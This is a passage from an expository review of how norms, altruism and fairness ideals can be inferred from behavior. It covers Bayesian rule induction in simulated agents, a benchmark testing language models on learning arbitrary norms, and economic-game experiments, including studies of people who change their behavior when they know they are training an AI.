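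The program identified this norm or an equivalent one when the robot ignored it in up to 20% of runs. At 25% and above, its best explanation in some trials was that there was no norm. The norm applied only after certain moves, so each run contained little evidence of it, and the program initially gave "no norm" a probability of one half. The program was also given the true share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm, which an observer of a real community would have to estimate. Both methods assume this share is the same everywhere, so they would have trouble with people who obey only when somebody is watching.

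### An orchard with five norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested a newcomer among agents who both pursue their own interests and follow norms. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They earn 1 point for every apple they eat and lose 0.01 points for every action. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and a visible role.

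Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, nobody may take apples from another agent's territory, the cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted, and the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The agents collect apples while obeying the prohibitions. When something triggers a duty, such as pollution passing 30%, the agent concerned stops collecting apples and plans how to fulfill the obligation.

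The newcomer starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 5%. Some are pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing north. The newcomer then watches what the others do and updates its belief in each rule ν separately:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,\nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

This is Bayes' rule with the noisy-choice formula and β = 1. Breaking a prohibition lowers an action's value Q by 1, so a violation is less likely if the rule exists.

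Suppose an agent can take a neighbor's apple or leave it, and nothing else affects the choice. Without the norm, taking the apple is worth 1 more than leaving it, so the agent leaves it 27% of the time. With the norm, the disutility of the violation cancels the gain, and the agent leaves it 50% of the time. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.86. Ten of them raise the newcomer's belief from 5% to 95%, the level at which it starts to follow the rule itself. Each apple taken cancels only about 60% of the evidence from one left alone, so an occasional theft doesn't rule out the norm.

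The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps without seeing any sanctions, while methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions can need millions of steps. However, the experienced agents were certain of the norms and motivated to follow them, so the test included no deliberate violators. The test shows that a newcomer can learn norms from agents who give up gains to follow them, but not how many self-interested violators there could be before the method failed.

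### A norm that is hard to satisfy and a norm that does not exist

The newcomer never became convinced that farmers have to pay cleaners. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was only 40%. Oldenburg and Tan think this was because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples. The farmer often failed to pay, and the newcomer concluded that there was no obligation.

The error comes from assuming that people who try to follow a norm will usually succeed. Suppose that farmers would pay on 5% of occasions without a norm, and that a farmer who tries to pay succeeds 30% of the time. An observer sees three payments in ten occasions. If the observer expects an obligated farmer to succeed 90% of the time, this record lowers the odds that the norm exists by a factor of about 1,200. If the observer knows how hard it is to pay and expects 30%, the same record raises the odds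 by a factor of about 25.

A failed attempt to follow a norm is also evidence for it. A farmer who chases a cleaner and fails to catch up has given up time they could have spent eating apples. Oldenburg and Tan's formula scores individual actions, so in principle a chase should count in favor of the norm, but in practice this wasn't enough. They suggest that better learners should distinguish unintentional failure from the absence of a norm. The same difficulty arises with people who break a norm by mistake or because they lack the means to follow it.

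The newcomer also learned norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. Nobody had done so, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition".

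Other false rules were near-copies of real ones. An agent who cleans the river whenever pollution exceeds 30% also cleans it whenever pollution exceeds 40%. The newcomer evaluated each rule as if it were the only one, so it didn't take into account that the first rule already explained the evidence for the second.

Such errors can spread when learners watch each other. In another experiment, three agents started with no established norms, tried out rules they thought might exist, and treated each other's behavior as evidence. They converged on shared norms, but many were useless, such as not moving while facing east. Agreement in such a community shows that agents expect the same things of each other, but not that anyone intended the rule.

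### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models in the newcomer's place. They wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't pass by recalling familiar customs. One norm allows people to leave only by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and a third requires people to queue in a zigzag. Some depend on shirt color, so people in orange, green and blue must use different doors.

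The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, with tasks such as finding a seat and then leaving. The program controls the other agents, at least one of which doesn't know the norm and takes the shortest path. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to act, watch and revise a written guess at the norm. It then carries that guess into new tests, in the same café and in an unfamiliar place such as a library. In every test, the shortest path breaks the norm.

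The first two columns of the table show how often the newcomer completed its task without a violation. The last shows the average share of its goals that it completed, whether or not it broke the norm:

| Model | No violations, café | No violations, new place | Goals completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
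| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew it, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm. Four smaller open models succeeded in less than 4% of the café tests. People succeeded in 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tests are solvable, not how well an average person does.

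Li and colleagues found that the models' statements became more accurate mainly after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behavior. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody could move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction. NormGym marks every violation, so the first of those moves was enough to disprove the rule, but the model dropped it only after being sanctioned for a move of its own.

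The design of the test may explain part of this pattern. The prompt stated in words when the model had received a sanction, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. The model's memory held only the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with sanctions, so it lost long stretches of compliance without sanctions. People who took the test reported relying mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

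The models also added rules of their own. For one queueing norm, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. Overall, 43% of the rules in its final statements had no basis in the norm. The orchard newcomer similarly tended to accept too many rules, although the two systems work very differently.

The models didn't simply copy what everyone did. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm itself, though in one of the two failures it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way.

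Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms, both to choose compliant actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It then completed 13.7% of tests on the other 17 norms without a violation, up from zero. It became much better at the judgments it was trained to make, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

### What sanctions add, and when they mislead

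An observer can't always tell from conduct alone whether people are following a norm or acting for some other shared reason. If people avoid a lawn only because it is muddy, they are unlikely to scold someone who crosses it, so a scolding suggests that they have a reason besides the mud. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions also motivate people to comply. Even the conduct of someone who obeys only from fear of a penalty is evidence of what the norm is.

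The value of a sanction depends on how much more often it follows a violation than other behavior. Let q be the chance that an observer sees a sanction after an action if a norm forbids that action, and m the chance if no norm does. A sanction multiplies the odds of the norm by q/m, and the absence of one multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − m). The table gives four invented cases:

| Sanctions | q | m | Effect of a sanction on the odds | Effect of no sanction |
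|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and public | 80% | 1% | × 80 | × 0.20 |
| Rare | 5% | 1% | × 5 | × 0.96 |
| Common, but the observer sees a tenth of them | 8% | 0.1% | × 80 | × 0.92 |
| Common, but often misdirected | 80% | 40% | × 2 | × 0.33 |

When sanctions are rare, an unpunished action is almost no evidence that the action is allowed. It would take 17 unpunished instances to halve the odds that a norm forbids the action. Sanctions may be rare because people tolerate violations or because hardly anyone commits them. In the second case, the observer can still learn from what people do, so methods that use both conduct and sanctions as evidence have an advantage.

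When sanctions are private, an observer learns more slowly, though each sanction it sees is as informative as before. The greater danger is assuming that sanctions are public when they aren't. Suppose an observer sees ten violations and no sanctions. If nine in ten sanctions happen out of sight, the observer should roughly halve the odds that the norm exists. An observer who expects to see every sanction would cut those odds by a factor of about nine million. A newcomer that learns mainly from the sanctions it receives, as the NormGym models did, could still learn in such a community, but only by breaking the norms first.

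Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that can fire a punishing beam at others nearby. Every agent can see a record of who fired at whom, and an agent that could have fired but didn't counts as approving. From this record, each agent learns to predict what the group disapproves of, and gets an extra motive to punish the same things. In two simulated problems that required cooperation, groups of these agents took less advantage of each other and earned more.

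Vinitsky and colleagues compare the beam to a car horn and count every moment when a nearby driver doesn't honk as approval. On this reading, a driver who rolls through a stop sign gets approval from every driver behind who doesn't care. On an empty road, where violations are most common, nobody is there to approve or disapprove, so the record contains nothing about that situation.

A horn can also be ambiguous, since drivers honk to warn as well as to scold. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that the context usually makes the meaning clear. If warnings and personal quarrels occur at random, they raise m and weaken the evidence, but an observer can compensate with more data.

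More data doesn't help when people consistently sanction the wrong behavior. If drivers annoyed by the delay often honk at someone who stops fully at an empty intersection, an observer will infer a norm against stopping. Tan and Ong's model offers a partial safeguard because it accounts for the onlooker's own desires. An objection from someone who gains by it is weaker evidence than one from a bystander with nothing at stake. A pedestrian who objects when a car rolls through also has an interest in the matter, so the observer needs to hear from people whose interests differ. Similarly, the detours around the lawn were stronger evidence because the walkers had different destinations.

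## Economic games: separating selfish and norm-following people

In a simulated community, the programmer decides which agents follow the norms. With real people, the experimenter isn't told who follows them, but in some economic games the experimenter at least knows what a purely selfish person would do.

In the dictator game, one player receives some money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about their own money gives nothing, so any gift shows another motive.

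In the public-goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common pot. Suppose each of four players has $10, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar contributed, so the selfish choice is again to give nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with $25 and the others with $15.

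A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may expect the others to contribute nothing. The dictator game avoids this ambiguity because the second player makes no decisions.

In both games, experimenters set the payoff of every option, so they can vary the cost of helping. An analyst watching drivers at a stop sign, by contrast, has to guess how much they want to save time. Villin and Dimitrakakis separated altruism from personal interest by changing people's partners, and changing the payoffs is another way to do this.

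### Measuring the norm separately from behavior

Someone who gives away $5 in a dictator game may be acting out of kindness or following a norm. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter needs a measure of the norm that doesn't depend on what dictators do. Krupka and Weber obtained one in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) by paying people to guess what others consider appropriate.

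The experimenters described a dictator game to 199 people who never played it. These raters judged each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, they picked one choice at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session. The bonus rewards raters for reporting what they think the group believes, even if they disagree.

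Raters saw one of two versions. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. Both versions allow the same final splits. The table shows average ratings for some of them, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Final split (dictator, other player) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
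| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters agreed that an equal split is appropriate and that keeping everything is not. They disagreed about giving everything away. In the standard version, 43% of raters called it very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate, so an average rating near zero can reflect disagreement.

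Krupka and Weber then assumed that a dictator chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

Here π(a) is the dictator's payoff, V is the value of that money to the dictator, N(a) is the action's rating, and γ is how much the dictator cares about the norm. Suppose each dollar is worth the same to a dictator, who would give up $2.85 for one rating point. In the standard version, splitting equally instead of keeping everything costs $5 and gains 1.67 points, worth $4.76, so the dictator keeps everything. In the bully version, the gain is 1.83 points, worth $5.22, so the dictator splits equally.

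The ratings predict that more people will split equally in the bully version, and that those who don't will more often take everything, because taking a little is already inappropriate. Both predictions held for 106 students who each played one version. Across several experiments, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately.

This comparison also helps to separate norms from altruism. Someone who cares only about how much each player ends up with should choose the same split in both versions. Behavior changed even though only the description and starting amounts differed, so concern for others' payoffs can't be the whole explanation. But each student played only one version, so the experiment doesn't show which individuals were following the norm.

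### How reliable the ratings are

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. They found that the norms were stable across the three groups, which suggests that people did not adjust their idea of the norm to suit their own interests.

In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating experiment with 751 Americans and again found that people rate taking as less appropriate than giving. However, almost half of those who received Krupka and Weber's task misunderstood it at first. Paying people made no significant difference to their ratings.

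A simpler method is to ask people directly how socially appropriate each choice is. This produced a gap between giving and taking about twice as large, and predicted the original students' choices slightly better. Huffman and colleagues warn that direct questions may work less well for controversial norms, since people may give the answer that makes them look good. That could matter a lot for a norm such as stopping at an empty intersection.

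In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) try to predict such ratings from the payoffs alone. They assume that each player is dissatisfied with an outcome to the extent that other possible outcomes would have paid that player more. In their theory, the most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction.

If the players divide $10 in whole dollars and value each dollar equally, an equal split gives each player a dissatisfaction of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, for a total of 30. If the dictator keeps everything, the dictator's dissatisfaction is 0 and the other player's is 55. The equal split has the lowest total, so the theory rates it highest, as the raters did. But a $6–$4 split has a total of 31, which gives it a rating of 0.92 on the theory's scale, far above the raters' 0.14. The basic theory also gives the same ratings to the standard and bully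 versions, because it doesn't account for who owned the money at the start. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov propose giving more weight to the dissatisfaction of a player with a claim to the money.

### Paying to follow a pointless rule

Ratings measure what the norm is, but people also differ in how much they care about norms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured this difference in an experiment published in 2016. Participants guided a figure past red traffic lights on a screen. The stated rule was to wait for green, but waiting cost participants money, and nobody was punished for crossing on red.

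Waiting helps no other player, so altruism is an unlikely reason for it. When the experimenters grouped participants by how long they had waited, the groups that had waited longer sustained their contributions in a repeated public-goods game better than those that had waited less.

A task like this could identify which demonstrators tend to follow rules before a system learns from them. But it measures a general tendency, so a person who waits at a pointless red light might still ignore a norm about sharing.

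### Finding types in mixed data

Most recordings don't come with a rule-following test, so analysts have to infer the types from the behavior itself. A mixture model treats the data as coming from several latent types in unknown proportions. If q_k is the share of people who belong to type k, and f_k is the probability that someone of that type would produce person i's record, the probability of the record is

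$$P(\text{record}_i) = \sum_k q_k\, f_k(\text{record}_i)$$

Suppose that 60% of people are norm-followers who share 90% of the time, and 40% are selfish people who share 10% of the time. Overall, people share 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of the time. A policy cloned from the pooled data would also share 58% of the time, which matches neither type.

If each person plays only once, the data can't distinguish this population from one in which everybody shares 58% of the time. Repeated play can. The table shows what to expect when everyone plays four rounds:

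| Rounds in which a person shares | Two types | One type sharing 58% of the time | Probability of being a norm-follower, given two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 3% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 12% | 17% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 0.992 |
| 4 | 39% | 11% | 0.9999 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For a person who shares in three of four rounds, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.992$$

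An analyst doesn't know the shares or the sharing rates in advance. The usual way to find them is an alternating procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current guess and Bayes' rule to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each type.
2. Recalculate the types' shares and sharing rates, counting each person toward each type in proportion to those probabilities.

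Suppose the analyst guesses that the two types are equally common and share 70% and 30% of the time. If the data match the two-type column above, the first pass changes the estimates to 58% of people being the more generous type, with the two types sharing 88% and 17% of the time. The second pass gives 59%, 91% and 11%. Further passes approach the true values of 60%, 90% and 10%.

Each pass improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so analysts often try several starting points. They also have to choose the number of types.

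Like LEOS-IL, the mixture model finds clusters but can't determine which one expresses the norm. The analyst chooses which cluster to call "norm-followers." Krupka and Weber's ratings could help with that choice, because they are evidence about the norm from outside the recorded choices.

### Three types of student

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a mixture model to the choices of students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, then made the same choices three months later. The choices varied in how much it cost to help or harm the partner and in whether the student was ahead of or behind the partner. In 78 of the choices, the partner had supposedly just done something kind or unkind.

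The model assumes that a student values an outcome at (1 − w) times their own payoff plus w times the partner's. The weight w can depend on who is ahead and on how the partner behaved. Choices follow the noisy-choice formula. The altruism weight, w/(1 − w), is the most the student would pay, in dollars, to give the partner another dollar. With w = 0.25, that is 33 cents.

Bruhin and colleagues didn't define the types beforehand. For the 160 students whose choices were consistent enough to analyze, the model found three:

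| Type | Approximate share | Would pay to give the partner $1 when ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | 10% | No significant amount | Would pay 78 cents to take $1 away |

None of the types was purely selfish. Simulations showed that the method would have found a selfish type if there had been one. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies tested cheap forms of help less carefully and so classified moderate altruists as selfish. Someone who will pay 15 cents but not 50 looks selfish if helping always costs at least 50 cents.

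The types were fairly stable. After three months, 76% of students still belonged to the same type. The smallest type was less stable, since only 57% of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

The types also helped predict whether students would repay a partner's trust in other games. Personality, demographic and cognitive measures explained 6% of the variation in this behavior, and adding the predictions of the three-type model raised this to 35%. Adding separate estimates for each student raised it only to 37%. However, students who were averse to being behind repaid trust more often than the model predicted, so a type learned in one game can give wrong predictions in another.

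### Disagreement about the number of types

No standard statistical test determines how many types a mixture model should have. Bruhin and colleagues chose the number that assigned students to types most clearly, relative to how well the model fitted. A two-type model did not identify the students who were averse to being behind as a separate type. A four-type model split the moderate altruists, and its estimates changed between sessions.

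Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, also found three types, but different ones. They used four datasets covering 1,731 people, broadly representative of French and German speakers in Switzerland:

- Inequality-averse people made up 45% to 53% of each dataset. They would pay to help those worse off and to reduce the income of those better off.
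- Altruistic people made up 30% to 42%. They would pay to help those worse off but not to harm those better off.
- Predominantly selfish people made up 10% to 24%.

Part of the difference probably comes from who took part. Bruhin and colleagues cite evidence that young, highly educated people are less averse to inequality than others, and their participants were all university students. The definition of "selfish" may also matter, because a "predominantly" selfish person can still help occasionally when it costs little.

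Fehr and colleagues grouped people by their choices, without assuming how they value money. But the researcher has to decide how far a person's choices may lie from the center of a group, and that distance determines the number of groups. A setting that produced two groups merged selfish people with inequality-averse people in one dataset and with altruists in another. In three of the four datasets, settings that produced four or five groups added only tiny groups.

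With three types, Fehr and colleagues correctly predicted 67% to 73% of choices that they hadn't used to fit the model. Separate estimates for each person did about equally well. Three types therefore seem enough to summarize people's choices in these games, but the two studies found different sets of three. An analyst who applied one population's types to another could misclassify many people.

### When norm-followers disagree about the norm

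The two Swiss studies classify people by which outcomes they prefer. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) instead tries to separate what people consider fair from how much they care about fairness.

The 96 participants were first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about $50, and chose how much to invest in each of two games. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a rate of return, which either doubled or quadrupled the investment. In each game, the participant then proposed how to divide their own and their partner's combined income. Payment went through codes and a separate accounting office, so neither the researchers nor the other students could find out what anyone had earned.

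Suppose Anna invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while Ben invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals for dividing the 1,000 kroner:

- Strict egalitarians divide the total equally, so Anna's fair share is 500.
- Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their investment but not for their luck, so Anna's fair share is two-thirds, or 667.
- Libertarians let people keep what they produce, so Anna's fair share is 800.

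If Anna keeps 800, she may be a libertarian acting fairly, or a strict egalitarian who takes 300 more than she thinks is fair. A second game can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose Anna invests 100, and a partner with the same high rate of return invests 200, for a total of 1,200. A libertarian who acts fairly keeps 400. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, a person takes the fair amount plus a fixed fraction of the total, and this fraction is larger for people who care less about fairness. A strict egalitarian who took an extra 30% of the total in the first game would therefore keep 600 + 360 = 960 in the second.

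The researchers fitted a mixture model of the three ideals, letting concern for fairness vary between participants. They estimated that 43.5% of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. About 35% of participants cared so little about fairness that they would usually give nothing, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the rest compromised between their ideal and self-interest.

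Self-interest therefore contaminated most participants' demonstrations. Of the 96 participants, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required. The model could still estimate how common each ideal was, because people's offers changed with the investments and rates of return even when they kept too much for themselves. But it couldn't reliably assign individuals to ideals, and it included only the three ideals the researchers had listed.

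Cappelen and colleagues found little sign that people choose whichever fairness ideal pays them best. Participants claimed an average of 73% of the total when the ideals could imply different splits and 71% when they all implied an equal split, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

These results suggest that norm-followers may not form a single cluster. A libertarian and a strict egalitarian may both act as they think right and still divide the same income differently. If a group has no shared rule for a situation, a method that assumes there is one will learn either one side's rule or a made-up compromise.

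### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could learn how altruistic a group is by watching its members. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of *Overcooked*. Earlier research had suggested that Latino participants would be more altruistic.

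Each player cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen and earned 10 points per soup. In the first of three one-minute rounds, the player had onions close to the stove, while a second cook had to walk much farther for them. Players didn't know that the second cook, which regularly called for help, was a program. They could leave onions for it on a counter between the two halves, which left less time for their own soup.

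In this round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In the second round, players worked on the harder side, and a randomly chosen half of them received help. The players who received help shared more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about the same amount, so a player's generosity depended partly on recent experience.

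Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents on the 2,958 times that a player picked up and delivered an onion in the first round. In 476 of these, the player gave the onion away. They pooled the deliveries within each group and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusted a reward function until an agent following it visited each situation about as often as the group had. They also trained two reference agents, one only on deliveries in which the player gave the onion away and one only on the rest.

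On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the agent trained on Latino participants learned a value of 0.27 for the other cook having an onion, while the agent trained on White participants learned 0.08. The first agent's reward function also assigned sharing a higher value relative to cooking than the second agent's did, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. The layouts varied in whether sharing took more or less effort than cooking.

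The researchers then gave the agents a different task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses, and running out of money carried a penalty. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

This shows that a learned value can guide behavior in a new task, but Oliveira and colleagues did part of the transfer by hand. They decided that "the other cook has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money" and carried over the learned numbers. An agent that values the other's resources at 0.27 would be expected to donate more than one that values them at 0.08. The researchers didn't ask people from either group to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents donate as those people would.

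The cooking game is also limited because, unlike in most economic games, participants lost no money by sharing. They received $2 however many soups they delivered, so they gave up only points. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if points were worth money. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. The researchers suggest that gender and political leaning also influenced sharing and deserve further study.

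### What happens when selfish and generous people are averaged

The spread within each group was much larger than the difference between the group averages. The averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between individuals, so knowing a person's group does little to predict how generous they are.

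Both standard deviations are also larger than the averages. Nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so the data must be lopsided, with many people sharing little and some sharing a lot. For example, the Latino figures would fit a group in which 42% of people share 0.57 onions per soup and the rest share none, and the White figures would fit a group in which 31% share 0.45 and the rest share none. These types are invented, and some of the real spread must be chance, since players handled only about ten onions each in the first round. But a group's average may not describe any of its members.

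An averaged value can also give wrong predictions when the cost of helping changes. Bruhin and colleagues estimated that the average student in their study would pay 33 cents to give $1 to a partner who had less. If giving the dollar costs 50 cents, an agent with this average value refuses, although strong altruists would usually pay. If it costs 25 cents, the agent pays, although moderate altruists, who make up half the group, would usually refuse. The average also doesn't show that a minority would pay to make a richer partner worse off.

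In a University of Washington article about the cooking study, senior author Rajesh Rao predicts that the approach would scale with more data, and more varied data, about each culture. But as with the drivers at the stop sign, more data wouldn't separate a group's selfish members from its generous ones unless the method also modeled different types of people.

Even a perfect estimate of average behavior can be far from what people consider fair. In the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, participants offered their partners 27% of the total on average. Any of the three fairness ideals would have produced an average offer of 50%, because the shares an ideal assigns to the two members of a pair add up to 100%. An agent trained to match the average participant would keep almost three-quarters of the money.

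## Experiments on people who know they are training an AI

A choice in an economic game normally affects only the money at stake. If players know that an AI will learn from their choices, they also have to consider how the AI will treat people later. They may then demonstrate the behavior they want from the AI instead of behaving as they ordinarily would.

Several experiments on people who know they are training an AI use the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum such as $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the players divide the money as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often refuse offers below about 30% of the total. Refusing a low offer is a sanction that costs the responder a little money and the proposer more.

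### Giving up money to train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people each respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They told the other 103 nothing about training.

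The stakes were tiny because participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. The follow-up session would pay 15%, so participants had a reason to refuse low offers now if they thought this would lead to better ones later.

Participants who knew they were training an AI refused more unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues defined as $1 to $3. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between people. The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no significant difference.

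A second experiment tested whether these participants were only trying to get better offers for themselves. This time 127 people expected to face the AI they trained, 107 knew that only other participants would face it, and 101 were told nothing about training. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the third group, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also refused $4 offers more often than the third group. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the results were similar when participants knew that nobody in the study would face the AI.

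*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments, again whether or not participants could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The article describes payouts of $1 to $6, but offers of that size were worth only 5 to 30 cents in the 2023 experiments.

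The shift also outlasted the training. When participants returned to play again, the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before still refused unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. If so, an analyst can't recover people's ordinary behavior just by telling them the training is over.

In all of these experiments, the AI would later make offers, so refusing low ones could plausibly teach it to be more generous. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants instead trained an AI that would respond to offers, either their own or other people's. A participant who accepted $2 out of $10 earned $2 immediately and might also teach the AI to accept such offers, then offer it $2 and keep $8.

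Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when training AI. This fits *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015), which found that more reflective people accept more unfair offers. The refusals are evidence against deliberate self-interest, but participants could still have decided, after careful thought, that an AI should reject unfair offers.

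### What a refusal implies about a person

Suppose an analyst wants to use these responses to learn how much someone dislikes being behind. Let α be the weight the person gives to each dollar by which the other player is ahead. A responder who accepts x dollars out of 10, where x is at most 5, ends up 10 − 2x dollars behind. The value of accepting is then

$$U(x) = x - \alpha\,(10 - 2x)$$

Refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses whenever α is greater than x/(10 − 2x):

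| Offer | Dollars behind after accepting | Responder refuses if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| $2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| $4 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who refuses $2 but accepts $3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75. Someone who refuses $3 but accepts $4 has an α between 0.75 and 2.

Suppose Maya's α is 0.5. She normally accepts $3, which is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her. Then she learns that her responses will train an AI, and she values the lesson from each refusal at T = 2. She now refuses $3 but still accepts $4, which is worth 3 to her. An analyst who ignores the training concludes that her α is between 0.75 and 2, a range that excludes the true value.

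An AI acting on Maya's behalf could then make choices she would dislike. Suppose it can get $5 for her and $8 for someone else, or $3 for each of them. The first option is worth 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 to her and the second is worth 3, so she prefers the first. But the second looks better for any α above 0.67, which includes the whole inferred range, so the AI would give up $2 of her money to keep her from falling $3 behind.

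Watching Maya respond to more offers from the same $10 while she trains the AI may not correct the error. Her choices show only that 4α + T is more than 3 and 2α + T is less than 4. An α of 0.5 with a T of 2 satisfies both, and so does an α of 1 with no interest in teaching. In the earlier coin example, sharing in public likewise revealed only the combined strength of an outer penalty and an inner cost.

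The extra refusals of $4 in the second 2023 experiment could cause a larger error. In this model, refusing $4 implies an α above 2, so falling a dollar behind feels worse than losing two dollars. Perhaps few people are that averse to being behind, but many might give up 20 cents to influence an AI.

### Training an algorithm that decides for others

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used a dictator game, where the receiver has done nothing to provoke punishment. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, people can promote fairness by punishing someone who made a low offer. The researchers recruited 322 students in Frankfurt and paired them up. In each pair, the dictator made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points that the researchers later converted to euros. An algorithm then used those choices to predict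 what the dictator would do in a 31st case, and made that choice itself.

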